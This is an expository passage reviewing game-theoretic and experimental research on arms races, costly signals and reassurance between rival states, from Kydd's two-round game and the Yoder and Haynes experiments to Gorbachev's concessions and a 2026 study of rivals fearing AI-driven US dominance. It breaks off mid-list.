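In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the players are unsure about each other. In Acharya and Ramsay's *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (2013), they are unsure about the balance between attack and defence in current military technology, which is the same for both. The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if attack has the advantage and in a stag hunt if defence does. Each country privately estimates the balance, with a small error.

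Suppose two countries each estimate the balance between offence and defence. A positive number means that defence has the advantage, and the two estimates never differ by more than 1. A country whose estimate is below −1 is certain that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it arms. Suppose also that in the stag hunt, a country holds back only if it sees at least a 75% chance that its rival will too.

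1. A country will not hold back unless it is at least 75% sure that the rival's estimate is above −1. For this its own estimate has to be at least −0.5.
2. The rival reasons in the same way and arms if its estimate is below −0.5. The first country must therefore be 75% sure that the rival's estimate is above −0.5, which requires an estimate of its own of at least 0.
3. The rival can work this out too, so the requirement rises to 0.5, then to 1, and so on without end.

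Both countries always arm, however high their estimates are. A country whose estimate is just above 10 is certain that it is in a stag hunt. It is also certain that its rival is certain of this, certain that the rival is certain that it is certain, and so on through ten levels. It still arms, because at some further level it is no longer certain.

Higher-order doubt is doubt about what the other side believes about one's own beliefs. Acharya and Ramsay compare one version of their game to the economist Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, a variant of an older puzzle in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The general who sends the order wants a confirmation, and the general who confirms wants to know that the confirmation arrived. However many messages they exchange, the last sender cannot be sure that the last message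 arrived. Real leaders do not think through ten levels of belief, and Acharya and Ramsay treat these levels as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their counterparts see them.

In games like this one, the result holds whenever a country needs the chance of its rival's restraint to be above one half before it will hold back, so the loss from exploitation need not be large. Making the estimates more accurate does not make restraint possible, since the same argument works for an error of any size. Restraint becomes possible if the required chance is lower. In one of Acharya and Ramsay's examples, the required chance is one third, each country's estimate may miss the true balance by up to 1, and there is an equilibrium in which a country holds back if its estimate is above about 2.15.

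They then let the countries talk, and obtained three negative results:

- In the version that resembles the e-mail game, no exchange of messages leads either side to hold back.
- In the other two versions, talk by one side changes nothing, as long as the number of possible messages is finite.
- In those two versions, talk by both sides also fails if each has only two possible messages and matching the other's restraint brings little benefit. It is enough that a country needs a chance of more than 87.5% that the other will hold back, and that it always prefers an unarmed rival.

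Acharya and Ramsay do not know whether the last result holds more widely, and they leave open whether a richer exchange of messages could succeed. So they have not shown that diplomacy always fails under shared uncertainty. They conclude that offensive realism, which holds that states cannot risk trusting each other, is logically consistent. They add that their model cannot be used to determine when its assumptions fit the world.

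Talk has different effects in the two models because the players differ in different ways. Under private uncertainty, players have different costs, so some would give up more than others to learn what the rival will do, and some have a reason to sound tough. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, payoffs depend on the shared balance, and players differ only in their estimates of it. That model has no group like the fairly tough players, so every country sends whichever message is more likely to disarm its rival.

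Under private uncertainty, the contagion can stop once rivals have a fairly good idea of each other's costs, but under shared uncertainty it continues even if each side privately measures the balance almost perfectly. Baliga and Sjöström note, citing work on related games, that a sufficiently precise public signal can make restraint possible again. Both sides see a public signal and know that the other has seen it, which isn't true of a private estimate.

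Acharya and Ramsay think their model suits the period before the First World War, when governments were unsure how much new military technology favoured attack. They consider uncertainty about the rival's aims more relevant to the period before the Second World War. A government could face both kinds of uncertainty at once, but neither model covers that case.

### Rivals who meet again

Players who meet repeatedly can also escape the contagion without talk. In Balsgaard's repeated game, states hold back as long as both have done so. Once either arms, every state except the pacifists, whose cost is above *d*, arms for good. Costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

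In a single round, the states that arm are those with costs below *μ*/(1 − *d* + *μ*). In the repeated game, the cutoff for arming at the start is the smaller solution of

*δc*² − (1 − (1 − *δ*)(*d* − *μ*))*c* + (1 − *δd*)*μ* = 0,

where *δ* is the value of a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now, and has to be above one half. With *μ* at 0.2 and *δ* at 0.9, the results are:

| Share of pacifists | States that arm in a single round | States that arm at the start of the repeated game |
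|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 33% | 11% |

In the repeated game, many states hold back even though they would always arm in a single round, because arming would probably provoke the rival into arming forever. The second row shows the adverse effect of pacifists, who would not retaliate. In these formulas, however, the share of pacifists is 1 − *d*, so a larger share also means a smaller loss from being outarmed, and the two effects are hard to tell apart.

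Balsgaard offers the model as an explanation of why so few countries have nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, forecasters expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but there were only nine in 2015. The model fits this outcome, but so do explanations based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty or on domestic politics. The model also assumes that each state learns whether the other has armed before choosing again.

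Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) studied rivals with short and unreliable memories in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*. In each period, an old member of one group meets a young member of another. Each group is permanently trustworthy or untrustworthy. People remember only what they think their opponent did when they themselves were young, and they may be mistaken. Only the old member can speak, and if speaking is free, the message carries no information because every speaker prefers whichever message makes the listener more likely to hold back. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, a player gains by saying "Hawk" when the rival also says it, but here the listener cannot reply. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov suggest that a short answer from the listener could make free talk informative.

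A private message can have an effect if sending it reduces the speaker's payoff. In the equilibrium the paper describes, a trustworthy speaker with an alarming memory sometimes sends such a message to reassure the listener. Untrustworthy speakers imitate it just often enough to leave the listener's trust exactly at the threshold, and the listener responds with restraint some of the time. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 1, the trust threshold is one half, and the speaker thinks there is a 50% chance that the listener is untrustworthy. If sending the message reduces the speaker's payoff by 0.3, a trustworthy listener responds with restraint 73% of the time.

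Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that such messages prevent some conflicts between trustworthy groups but do not shorten those that break out. In their model, a conflict ends only when somebody mistakes hostility for restraint, so it lasts 20 periods on average if the error rate is 5%. The conclusion about prevention holds only if the message is costly enough. Below a certain cost, the speaker in their equilibrium sends the reassurance and then attacks anyway, and a listener who foresaw this would have no reason to hold back. The conclusion about duration is doubtful for the more costly messages, because an alarmed speaker can send one during a conflict too, and if the listener responds with restraint, the conflict ends early.

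If messages sometimes leak in the model, a leaked message that led to peace may convince all later generations that restraint is safe, while one that led to conflict may convince them that it is hopeless. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov call these outcomes a peace trap and a conflict trap, and both are possible no matter how rare leaks are. They therefore recommend public pledges where the public is likely to build on a first success, and private channels otherwise. Their recommendation depends on how later generations interpret a leak, which the payoffs do not determine.

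### Talk in the laboratory

The clearest test of Baliga and Sjöström's model is by Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*. At the University of Birmingham, 160 participants each played once against an anonymous partner, with 40 in each of four versions of the game. They chose between "X", which stood for arming, and "Y". The gain from arming alone was 5 points and the loss from being outarmed was 11. One player in ten had an arming cost of 3, four in ten had a cost of 5.1, and the remaining half had a cost of either 8 or 9, depending on the version. Khan chose the cost of 8 to satisfy the multiplier condition and the cost of 9 to violate it. In two of the versions, the partners could first send each other messages in their own words. The numbers who armed were:

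| Highest cost | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (condition fails) | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| 8 (condition holds) | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Arming did not spread as the first theorem predicts. When the condition failed, about half the players, those with the two lower costs, should have armed, and 22 did. When it held, all 40 should have armed, but only 26 did, and the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. Khan suspects that participants did not carry the reasoning through enough steps. The test was also weak, because a player with a cost of 8 who expected only the two lower-cost groups to arm would have been indifferent between arming and holding back, and one with a cost of 9 would have lost one point, worth 50 pence, by arming.

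Talk had a very large effect, but the second theorem probably doesn't explain it. That theorem assumes a small gain from arming alone, and in Khan's experiment the gain was almost half the loss from being outarmed. If the others had followed the three-group pattern, a player with a cost of 5.1 would have averaged −2.6 by posing as a dove and arming, against about −3.1 by saying "Hawk", so the pattern would have broken down. Participants held back from arming after talking even though many had a reason to deceive. They may have kept their word or trusted others to do so. Governments have far more at stake than a few pounds and may not behave the same way.

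Earlier experiments tested Aumann's objection directly in stag hunts with known payoffs. In Charness's experiment, as Khan describes it, participants played ten rounds in groups of six with changing partners. One partner gave the other a slip of paper stating which option the sender intended to play. When senders wrote the message before choosing their action, players coordinated on the better result, which they failed to do without messages. When senders chose their action first, behaviour changed. A sender who has already acted can use the message only to influence the other player, which is the situation Aumann had in mind. In a 2001 experiment by Clark and colleagues, also summarised by Khan, both partners sent messages at once. Agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to choose one particular option, as rivals in an arms race do.

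An experiment in McDaniel's *Coordination in games with incomplete information* (2011) comes closer to Acharya and Ramsay's concern. Pairs played a game that could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and only one player in each pair knew which. In some versions, that player could send a message before the pair chose their moves. According to Khan's summary, talk benefited the informed players only when the stag hunt carried little risk. Because one player knew the game for certain, the experiment did not reproduce the endless chain of doubts in the theory.

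Khan also tested Baliga and Sjöström's model of provocation. More players chose the aggressive option in some versions where a third party made a recommendation, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared the effects of messages and evidence of past behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. Players either received a message or saw what their partner had done in the previous round. Messages helped more in games where the payoffs gave players a reason to believe them, while seeing the partner's previous action helped more in games where they didn't.

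## How costly restraint can build trust

Restraint is harder to fake than talk, since a player that wants to exploit its rival gives up an opportunity every time it holds back. But restraint is risky for a trustworthy player, because the rival may arm. In his 2000 paper, Kydd worked out when trustworthy players will accept that risk and untrustworthy ones will not copy them. He developed the argument in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

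### A small round before a large one

Kydd's reassurance game has two rounds. In the version that Yoder and Haynes use, both players start with the same trust, *t*.

1. Chance makes each player trustworthy with probability *t* and untrustworthy otherwise. Each player learns only its own type.
2. In the first round, both players choose at the same time whether to arm or restrain themselves.
3. Each player sees what the other did and revises its trust.
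4. In the second round, both choose again, and the game ends.

In the second round, trustworthy players have stag hunt payoffs and untrustworthy players have prisoner's dilemma payoffs. First-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by a weight, *w*. If *w* is 0.2, a player that shows restraint when the other does not loses a fifth as much in the first round as it would in the second. The first round might represent an agreement on one class of missiles, and the second an agreement on the rivals' whole arsenals.

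An untrustworthy player always arms in the second round, because it has no later opportunity to protect. In the first round it may hold back to win the rival's trust. The game has four equilibria, depending on trust and on the weight of the first round:

| Equilibrium | Conditions | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling on restraint | High trust, small first round | Both types restrain themselves | Trustworthy players restrain themselves, untrustworthy ones arm |
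| Mixed | Low trust, small first round | Trustworthy players restrain themselves, untrustworthy ones sometimes do | Trustworthy players sometimes restrain themselves, untrustworthy ones arm |
| Separating | Low trust and a medium first round, or high trust and a large one | Trustworthy players restrain themselves, untrustworthy ones arm | Two trustworthy players restrain themselves, all others arm |
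| Pooling on arming | Low trust, large first round | Both types arm | Both types arm |

When trust is high, trustworthy players restrain themselves in the second round even if they have learned nothing from the first. An untrustworthy player therefore only has to avoid revealing that it is untrustworthy, and if the first round is small, it restrains itself and waits for the second.

When trust is low and the first round is small, untrustworthy players hold back in that round only some of the time. If they always held back, trustworthy players would learn nothing from seeing restraint and would arm in the second round. If they never did, restraint would prove good intentions, and an untrustworthy player would gain by faking it. Trustworthy players, in turn, risk restraint in the second round only some of the time.

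The separating equilibrium is the one that matters for reassurance. In it, two trustworthy players who hold back in the first round know each other's type from then on, however little they trusted each other at the start.

As in the single-round game, mutual arming is also an equilibrium at every level of trust, but Kydd leaves it out of his analysis. Yoder and Haynes argue that players can learn from restraint in the first round which result to aim for in the second, but at least one player must still expect restraint in the first.

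### How large the first step must be

Yoder and Haynes's payoffs let us calculate how much the first round must matter when trust is below one half and both players expect the types to separate.

An untrustworthy player that arms at once gets 2*w* if its rival is trustworthy and nothing otherwise, an average of 2*tw*. If it holds back instead, it gets *w* from a trustworthy rival and −*w* from an untrustworthy one, an average of (2*t* − 1)*w*. Pretending therefore costs it exactly *w*. In return, a trustworthy rival will restrain itself in the second round, and exploiting that restraint is worth 2. The chance of meeting such a rival is *t*, so the pretence brings in 2*t* on average. The untrustworthy player arms at once if

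*w* ≥ 2*t*.

A trustworthy player that holds back in the first round gets 2*w* from a trustworthy rival and −*w* from an untrustworthy one, an average of (3*t* − 1)*w*. By arming, it would get *tw* on average. Restraint therefore costs it (1 − 2*t*)*w*. In return, it has a chance *t* of mutual restraint in the second round, which is worth 2, so its gain is also 2*t*. It takes the risk if

*w* ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

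Both types gain the same amount from winning the rival's trust, but the trustworthy type gives up less to win it. For example, with trust at 40% and *w* at 1, either type gains 0.8. An untrustworthy player would lose 1 by holding back, so it arms, while a trustworthy player would lose only 0.2, so it holds back.

| Trust | Smallest first round that separates the types | Largest first round that separates the types |
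|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

If the first round is smaller than this range, untrustworthy players start to copy the signal, and if it is larger, trustworthy players will not send it. The range exists whenever there is any trust, because 1 − 2*t* is then less than 1, but it narrows as trust falls. The largest suitable first round is five times the smallest when trust is 40%, but only a quarter larger when trust is 10%. This happens because the losses that the two types suffer from restraint become more similar as trust falls. A player that expects to meet an untrustworthy rival has little chance of either cooperating with it or exploiting it.

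At 10% trust, rivals who aimed for the middle of the range, 0.225, could miss by about 11% in either direction and still be within it. They would also have to know the level of trust very accurately. The same first round would be too risky for a trustworthy player if trust were 8%, and an untrustworthy player would be willing to copy it if trust were 12%. The game assumes that both players know *t* and *w* exactly.

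A large loss from exploitation also narrows the range. If restraint alone yields −*L* instead of −1 for both types, the same reasoning gives a range from

2*t*/(*t* + (1 − *t*)*L*) to 2*t*/((1 − *t*)*L* − *t*),

as long as trust is too low for restraint in a single round. With trust at 40% and *L* at 9, the first round must be worth between 0.138 and 0.160 of the second, where an *L* of 1 allowed anything from 0.8 to 4. Rivals who fear a catastrophe if they hold back alone therefore need a small and precisely judged first step, even if they trust each other moderately.

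According to Kydd, cooperation between trustworthy states is possible "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with" (quoted in Yoder and Haynes). The calculation supports this, but at 10% trust only one pair in a hundred consists of two trustworthy players. Nine times in ten, a trustworthy player that takes the risk will find that its rival has armed. With *w* at 0.225, it gains on average only about 0.04 more than it would from two rounds of mutual arming, on a scale where mutual restraint in the second round is worth 2. A government could reasonably decide that so small an expected gain did not justify the political trouble of a concession that would probably fail.

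Kydd's signal is unusual in that the player sending it may lose nothing in the end. A trustworthy player that holds back gets 2*w*, the best result the first round offers, if the other player also holds back. But holding back is a risk, and Kydd's central result is that reassurance is possible if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

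### Too cheap or too risky

Offensive realists deny that such signals exist in practice. Yoder and Haynes call this argument a "Goldilocks problem" and trace it to the political scientists Evan Montgomery and Sebastian Rosato. A state that forgoes weapons gives up a chance to exploit others, but it also becomes easier to exploit, so restraint is costly for trustworthy states too. Offensive realists argue that when states feel insecure, even trustworthy ones will find a meaningful concession too dangerous to make. When exploitation is difficult or unlikely, untrustworthy states will also make the concession and wait for a better opportunity, so the concession doesn't reveal which states are trustworthy.

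The two halves of this argument correspond to the two ends of Kydd's range of first-round stakes. Restraint is too dangerous for either type when the stakes are above the range, and easy to fake when they are below it. Kydd replies that there must be some stakes in between at which the untrustworthy type arms and the trustworthy type does not. Both types lose the same amount if a rival exploits their restraint, but only the untrustworthy type also gives up the gain from exploiting the rival, so it has more reason to arm at any given level of fear.

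Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational states. They do not think Acharya and Ramsay's model resolves this incoherence, because the countries in it can only talk and have no costly first round. That objection is fair, but the players in Kydd's game are unsure only about each other's type. So his game does not show that a costly first round would overcome doubts about whether current technology favours attack, which is where Acharya and Ramsay's chain of suspicion begins.

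Kydd's reply also assumes that rivals can find a first round of the right size. His proof establishes that a suitable value of *w* exists, but weapons and politics limit the sizes of real concessions. A state with 10% trust might have only two concessions available, worth 0.05 and 0.5 of the main issue, and neither would separate the types. The realist objection would then be right about that rivalry, even though it fails as a general rule.

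### Concessions of weapons nobody needs

The cost of a concession may be hard to see. Harvey Averch, an economist at the research institute RAND, studied this problem for the United States Air Force in 1963. His *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control* compares two situations. In one, both superpowers want stable deterrence, in which neither would ever prefer to strike first. In the other, the United States wants stable deterrence while the Soviet Union secretly seeks superiority. Averch asked whether arms control talks would help American officials tell which situation they were in.

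He assumed that the United States was ahead. Soviet missiles stood largely unprotected and took a long time to fire because they used liquid fuel. Building more of them would not fix this, so the Soviet Union had to buy a new generation of weapons whether it wanted superiority or only a secure deterrent. Whichever it wanted, it would no longer need its existing missiles and would lose little by destroying them. It would therefore be equally willing to offer to do so in both cases, even under inspection, and under Bayes' rule the offer should not change American trust.

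An agreement to stop making new missiles would look more painful, and so more sincere, but those missiles too would be superfluous if they were still unreliable and the Soviet Union planned to rely on the next generation. In Kydd's game both players know *w*, whereas Averch's example implies that the state making a concession may be the only one that knows what the concession is worth, because that depends on the state's own plans.

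Civil defence was also hard to interpret, because a Soviet Union seeking superiority would need shelters to limit the damage from American retaliation, but a weaker state that merely feared attack would want them too. A treaty against shelters would distinguish the two only if shelters took longer to build than the new missiles. If shelters could be built quickly, a Soviet Union seeking superiority could sign the treaty, comply for years and abandon it once the missiles were ready.

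Confirming that the Soviet Union was destroying obsolete missiles as promised would not show inspectors whether it sought superiority, because a state seeking superiority had every reason to keep such a promise. Averch warned that such a state would also gain by lulling American suspicions. If American officials treated the destruction as a costly signal, they would trust the Soviet Union more without good reason, which could leave them worse off than if it had offered nothing.

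Averch suggested that the United States should sometimes propose agreements it expected the Soviet Union to refuse, because the pattern of refusals might be informative. In Kydd's game, this amounts to trying different first rounds to find one that the two types would answer differently. But refusals can also mislead, because a Soviet government that wanted only a secure deterrent might refuse to give up weapons that protected it in the meantime, while one planning to replace those weapons might agree. Averch claimed only that an agreement had to constrain what the rival could do later, not that arms control was harmful on balance.

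### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd's main historical example of successful reassurance is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, who became its leader in 1985. Gorbachev began with unilateral arms control initiatives. In December 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which abolished land-based intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union then withdrew from Afghanistan, announced large cuts to its conventional forces in Europe and gave up control of its Eastern European allies. In Kydd's view, an expansionist leader would have avoided these steps, and they eventually convinced even very suspicious Western observers that the Soviet Union had no plans to expand.

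The order of events resembles that in the game, with a modest step before the larger ones. The INF Treaty eliminated about 2,800 missiles, while the superpowers kept some 24,000 strategic warheads between them, according to the London Review of Books article *Will the INF Treaty do any good?* The article noted that both sides could still lay waste to most of the Northern Hemisphere. A Soviet leader who had misjudged Reagan would have lost little by signing.

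But a step that is safe for a trustworthy state may also be easy for an untrustworthy one. The treaty promised savings because both governments had planned to build more of the missiles, although destroying the existing ones and monitoring the result would cost money. On its own, the treaty may have been too small a step to distinguish a trustworthy state from an untrustworthy one. The Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe is much harder to explain as a pretence, because an expansionist state would have been giving up territory it wanted.

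In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok traces Gorbachev's approach to nuclear weapons and security mainly to domestic reform, because he and his circle wanted to lead the Soviet Union out of economic and political "stagnation". If so, some of the concessions may have been little sacrifice, since Gorbachev had his own reasons for making them. This raises Averch's problem again, because a government that needed to save money might have cut its forces whatever it intended to do later. But a leader who put domestic reform ahead of military competition had the preferences of a trustworthy type. Western observers would then have been right to trust him more, even if he had not made the cuts to reassure them.

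In Kydd's game, a player can take the first step while it still distrusts its rival, if the step is small enough. Wheeler, Baker and Considine reverse this order in *Trust or verification?*, arguing that Gorbachev accepted the INF Treaty's strict verification because he had already come to see Reagan as trustworthy. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg 1999) likewise describes growing trust at the end of the Cold War and uses it to explain Gorbachev's choices. If Wheeler and colleagues are right, the trust came before the risky step, so something other than a costly signal must have produced it.

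The book chapter *The End of the Cold War* examines the same Soviet initiatives and questions whether decision makers in Washington and Moscow were ever confident of each other's good intentions. In the game's separating equilibrium, players are certain of each other's type after the first round. If American leaders were still unsure after the INF Treaty and the Soviet withdrawals, the signals worked less well than Kydd's equilibrium implies, and some of the cooperation must have had other causes. Perhaps American leaders cooperated because they thought a weakening Soviet Union could do them little harm even if they had misjudged its intentions.

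The case also fits poorly with the assumption that a player's type is fixed. If liberalisation at home drove the progress in arms control, as Jervis thought, Gorbachev's concessions showed the West that Soviet preferences had changed, rather than that the Soviet Union had been trustworthy all along. Kydd's model explains how concessions could convey such a change, but not why it occurred. History is a weak test of the model because some combination of trust and stakes would fit almost any series of concessions or refusals.

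### Reassurance in the laboratory

An experimenter can set the level of trust, the players' types and the stakes, which historians have to guess at. Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, almost all undergraduates, for 18 sessions at Purdue University. In each session the participants played Kydd's game between 24 and 43 times, with a randomly chosen partner and a newly assigned type each time. The sessions produced 8,046 observations.

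Each participant knew the probability that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In the second round, a trustworthy player earned $1 for mutual restraint, $0.67 for arming alone, $0.33 for mutual arming and nothing for restraint alone. An untrustworthy player earned $0.67 for mutual restraint and $1 for arming alone, with the other two amounts unchanged. Adding one to the payoffs used above and dividing by three gives these amounts, so the separating range stays the same. The first round had a weight of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2.

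After the first round, participants saw what their partner had done. They then guessed the partner's type, earning $0.50 for a correct guess, and stated how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. Finally they played the second round. The model gives these equilibria for the 18 combinations of trust and weight:

| Trust | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Separating | Separating | Pooling on arming |
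| One half | Pooling on restraint | Pooling on restraint | Pooling on restraint | Pooling on restraint | Separating | Separating |
| Two thirds | Pooling on restraint | Pooling on restraint | Pooling on restraint | Pooling on restraint | Pooling on restraint | Separating |

The model therefore predicts that trustworthy players will restrain themselves in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations. In the remaining one, with a trust of one third and a weight of 2, a trustworthy player is exactly at the upper limit and has no strict preference. In 14 of the combinations, the model predicts that pairs of trustworthy players will always reach mutual restraint in the second round. Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation. In preliminary trials with a trust of one third, participants had cooperated far less than the model predicted, and if the model failed under favourable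 conditions, it would be unlikely to do better under harsher ones.

Restraint was a more reliable sign of trustworthiness when the first round mattered more, which is the direction Kydd had predicted. Trustworthy players held back about equally often when the first round had a weight of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and less often as the weight rose further. Untrustworthy players' restraint had already fallen sharply between weights of 0.2 and 0.4. Of the players who held back in the first round, fewer than 60% were trustworthy at a weight of 0.2, compared with nearly 85% at a weight of 2. Participants' trust also rose more after restraint in an important first round than in a trivial one.

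As a result, trustworthy pairs did best when the first round was moderately important. They reached mutual restraint in the second round least often at weights of 0.2 and 2. This pattern appeared even when trust was two thirds, where the model predicts that untrustworthy players will hide their type at every weight except 2. Many of them instead armed in the first round, so restraint was informative even where the model predicts it would not be.

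The amount of cooperation was much lower than predicted:

| Condition | Predicted mutual restraint in the second round | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust of two thirds, weight of 1 (best result of all) | 100% | 54% |
| Trust of one third, weights of 0.8 and 1 | 100% | 20–40% |

Both rows include only pairs of trustworthy players. When Yoder and Haynes combined all three levels of trust, the best weight was 0.6, and even at that weight these pairs succeeded only slightly more than 40% of the time.

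Some of this shortfall could be a rational response to other people's mistakes. If one in five trustworthy players arms out of excessive pessimism, the trust needed for restraint in a single stag hunt rises from 50% to 62.5%, because a trustworthy rival is no longer certain to hold back. Yoder and Haynes accounted for this by calculating the best choice given how participants behaved. Trustworthy players still armed 43.4% of the time in first rounds where restraint would have paid better. For example, with a trust of two thirds and a weight of 0.6, trustworthy players who held back at first earned an average of $0.91 over the game, while those who armed earned $0.65.

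Dislike of risk may account for part of this, but Yoder and Haynes also found a difference in beliefs. Among trustworthy players in conditions where holding back was the better choice, a partner's restraint raised trust by an average of 25 percentage points in those who had held back and 19 in those who had armed. The players who held back also guessed their partner's type correctly more often, 79% of the time against 65%. Yoder and Haynes infer that some people are disposed to assume the worst, which would make offensive realism a partly accurate description of behaviour even though it fails as a theory of rational choice. The comparison cannot show that pessimism caused the arming, since both may reflect something else about the players, such as how well they understood the game.

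Trustworthy players were also less likely to hold back in the first round when initial trust was lower, and trustworthy pairs reached mutual restraint more often at a trust of two thirds than at one half or one third. Yoder and Haynes take this as evidence against Kydd's claim that reassurance is possible whatever the initial trust. But Kydd claims that states can find suitable stakes, and the participants could not choose theirs. Fewer weights separate trustworthy from untrustworthy players when trust is lower, so some decline is consistent with the model. The results at weights of 0.8 and 1 with a trust of one third are a more serious problem for Kydd, because those stakes were suitable and trustworthy pairs still failed to reach mutual restraint most of the time.

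Students playing for less than a dollar a round may not behave like governments. Yoder and Haynes suggest that experienced officials might reason more carefully and come closer to the predictions. They also note that their participants, many of them economics students, probably understood abstract incentives better than most people. Behaviour did not change noticeably between the early and late games of a session, so inexperience with the game does not explain the results. The experiment gave players only one chance to reassure each other before the main round, whereas rival states might build trust through a series of steps.

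### Who finds restraint reassuring

In the laboratory, the trustworthy players who were reluctant to take a risk also learned less from a partner's restraint. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) found a similar pattern in two survey experiments on Americans' opinions of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

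Standard models assume that the cost of a signal determines how convincing it is. Kertzer and colleagues proposed that the audience also matters, because people tend to accept information that fits their general outlook and dismiss the rest. They call this motivated scepticism. In their experiments, the people who needed the least reassurance about Iran were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals drove opinions further apart.

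People's trust in a rival can diverge without any bias. Suppose a trustworthy rival is three times as likely to make a concession as an untrustworthy one. Under Bayes' rule, a person whose trust starts at 50% should move to 75% after seeing a concession, and one who starts at 10% should move only to 25%. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 50, although both have updated correctly on the same evidence. But under the same rule, a person who starts at 90% can rise only to 96%. If the most trusting people change their minds the most, as Kertzer and colleagues' explanation would allow, the sceptics must be giving the evidence less weight than the others do.

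Motivated scepticism makes it harder to find a concession within Kydd's range. A sceptical audience needs a larger concession than a Bayesian would, and that concession may be too risky for a trustworthy state to make. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a state has to know something about the outlook of the people it wants to reassure. Their evidence concerns the public, and officials may have better information and more practice in judging rivals. But officials in one government also differ in how much they trust a rival, whereas Kydd's game gives each state a single level of trust. If a treaty needs the consent of the most suspicious legislators, a concession that reassures everybody else may not be enough.

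## Reassurance when one side may soon become dominant

In Kydd's reassurance game, both players are as strong in the second round as in the first. A state that expects to become much stronger than its rival is harder to trust, because its good conduct today reveals little about what it will do once nobody can stop it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an extreme case, asking what the United States could do if its rivals feared that AI would soon give it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in every domain indefinitely. Rivals who expected the United States to use that advantage to threaten their survival might start a war to stop it from gaining it. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI can make any state dominant, but rivals' fear that it will could be dangerous even if it can't.

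### Four ways a signal can be costly

Patell and Guest start from a classification of costly signals that political scientists developed for threats. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader who ties hands faces a penalty later, but only for failing to follow through. The usual example is a public commitment that voters would punish the leader for breaking. A leader who sinks costs bears them at once, for instance by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

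Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two kinds differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the sender's later conduct changes the amount. Treating these as separate questions gives four kinds:

| | Later conduct makes no difference | Later conduct changes the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays now** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **Sender pays later** | Installment cost | Tied hands |

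An American nuclear base in an allied country combines two of these. The United States sinks the cost of building it, then pays for guards, upkeep and staff in installments. Quek roughly estimates these installments at $260 million a year for one European base. Since the sender may stop paying installments, a promise to pay them may itself need backing.

Bomb shelters for civilians are a reducible cost. The government pays for them in advance but recovers part of the expense if war comes, because the shelters reduce its losses. Quek also classes some American preparations during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as reducible costs. Shortly before Khrushchev proposed a settlement, he received a Soviet military intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties.

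Most real signals both sink costs and tie hands, which can change what they reveal. Mobilising troops, for example, costs money whether or not war follows, but it also makes a leader more willing to fight by making victory more likely. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) modelled both effects together and found that leaders can then bluff.

In December 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults to judge an imaginary country's threat to go to war over a piece of territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

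| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Reducible costs made the threat more believable even when they were low. Low sunk, tied-hands and installment costs did not, which fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. High sunk and tied-hands costs did help, but the difference between installment costs of 0 and 10 was not statistically significant.

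The ranking of the four kinds is less certain than it looks. A cost of zero is the same whatever it is called, yet the ratings in the first column range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone seems to have changed the ratings by more than a high cost did in three of the four rows.

Politicians may respond to costly signals much as the public does. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018) found that sunk costs and tied hands both influenced how members of the Israeli parliament judged resolve. But a state makes threats to convince its rival that it will act and offers reassurance to convince its rival that it will not, so a signal that serves one purpose may be useless for the other.

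### A rising state and a frightened rival

Patell and Guest turned Fearon's model round so that it deals with reassurance. They analyse four games, one for each kind of cost, with the same order of moves:

1. Chance makes the rising state trustworthy or untrustworthy ("restrained" or "aggressive", in Patell and Guest's terms), and only the rising state learns which. It then chooses the size of its signal, *m*.
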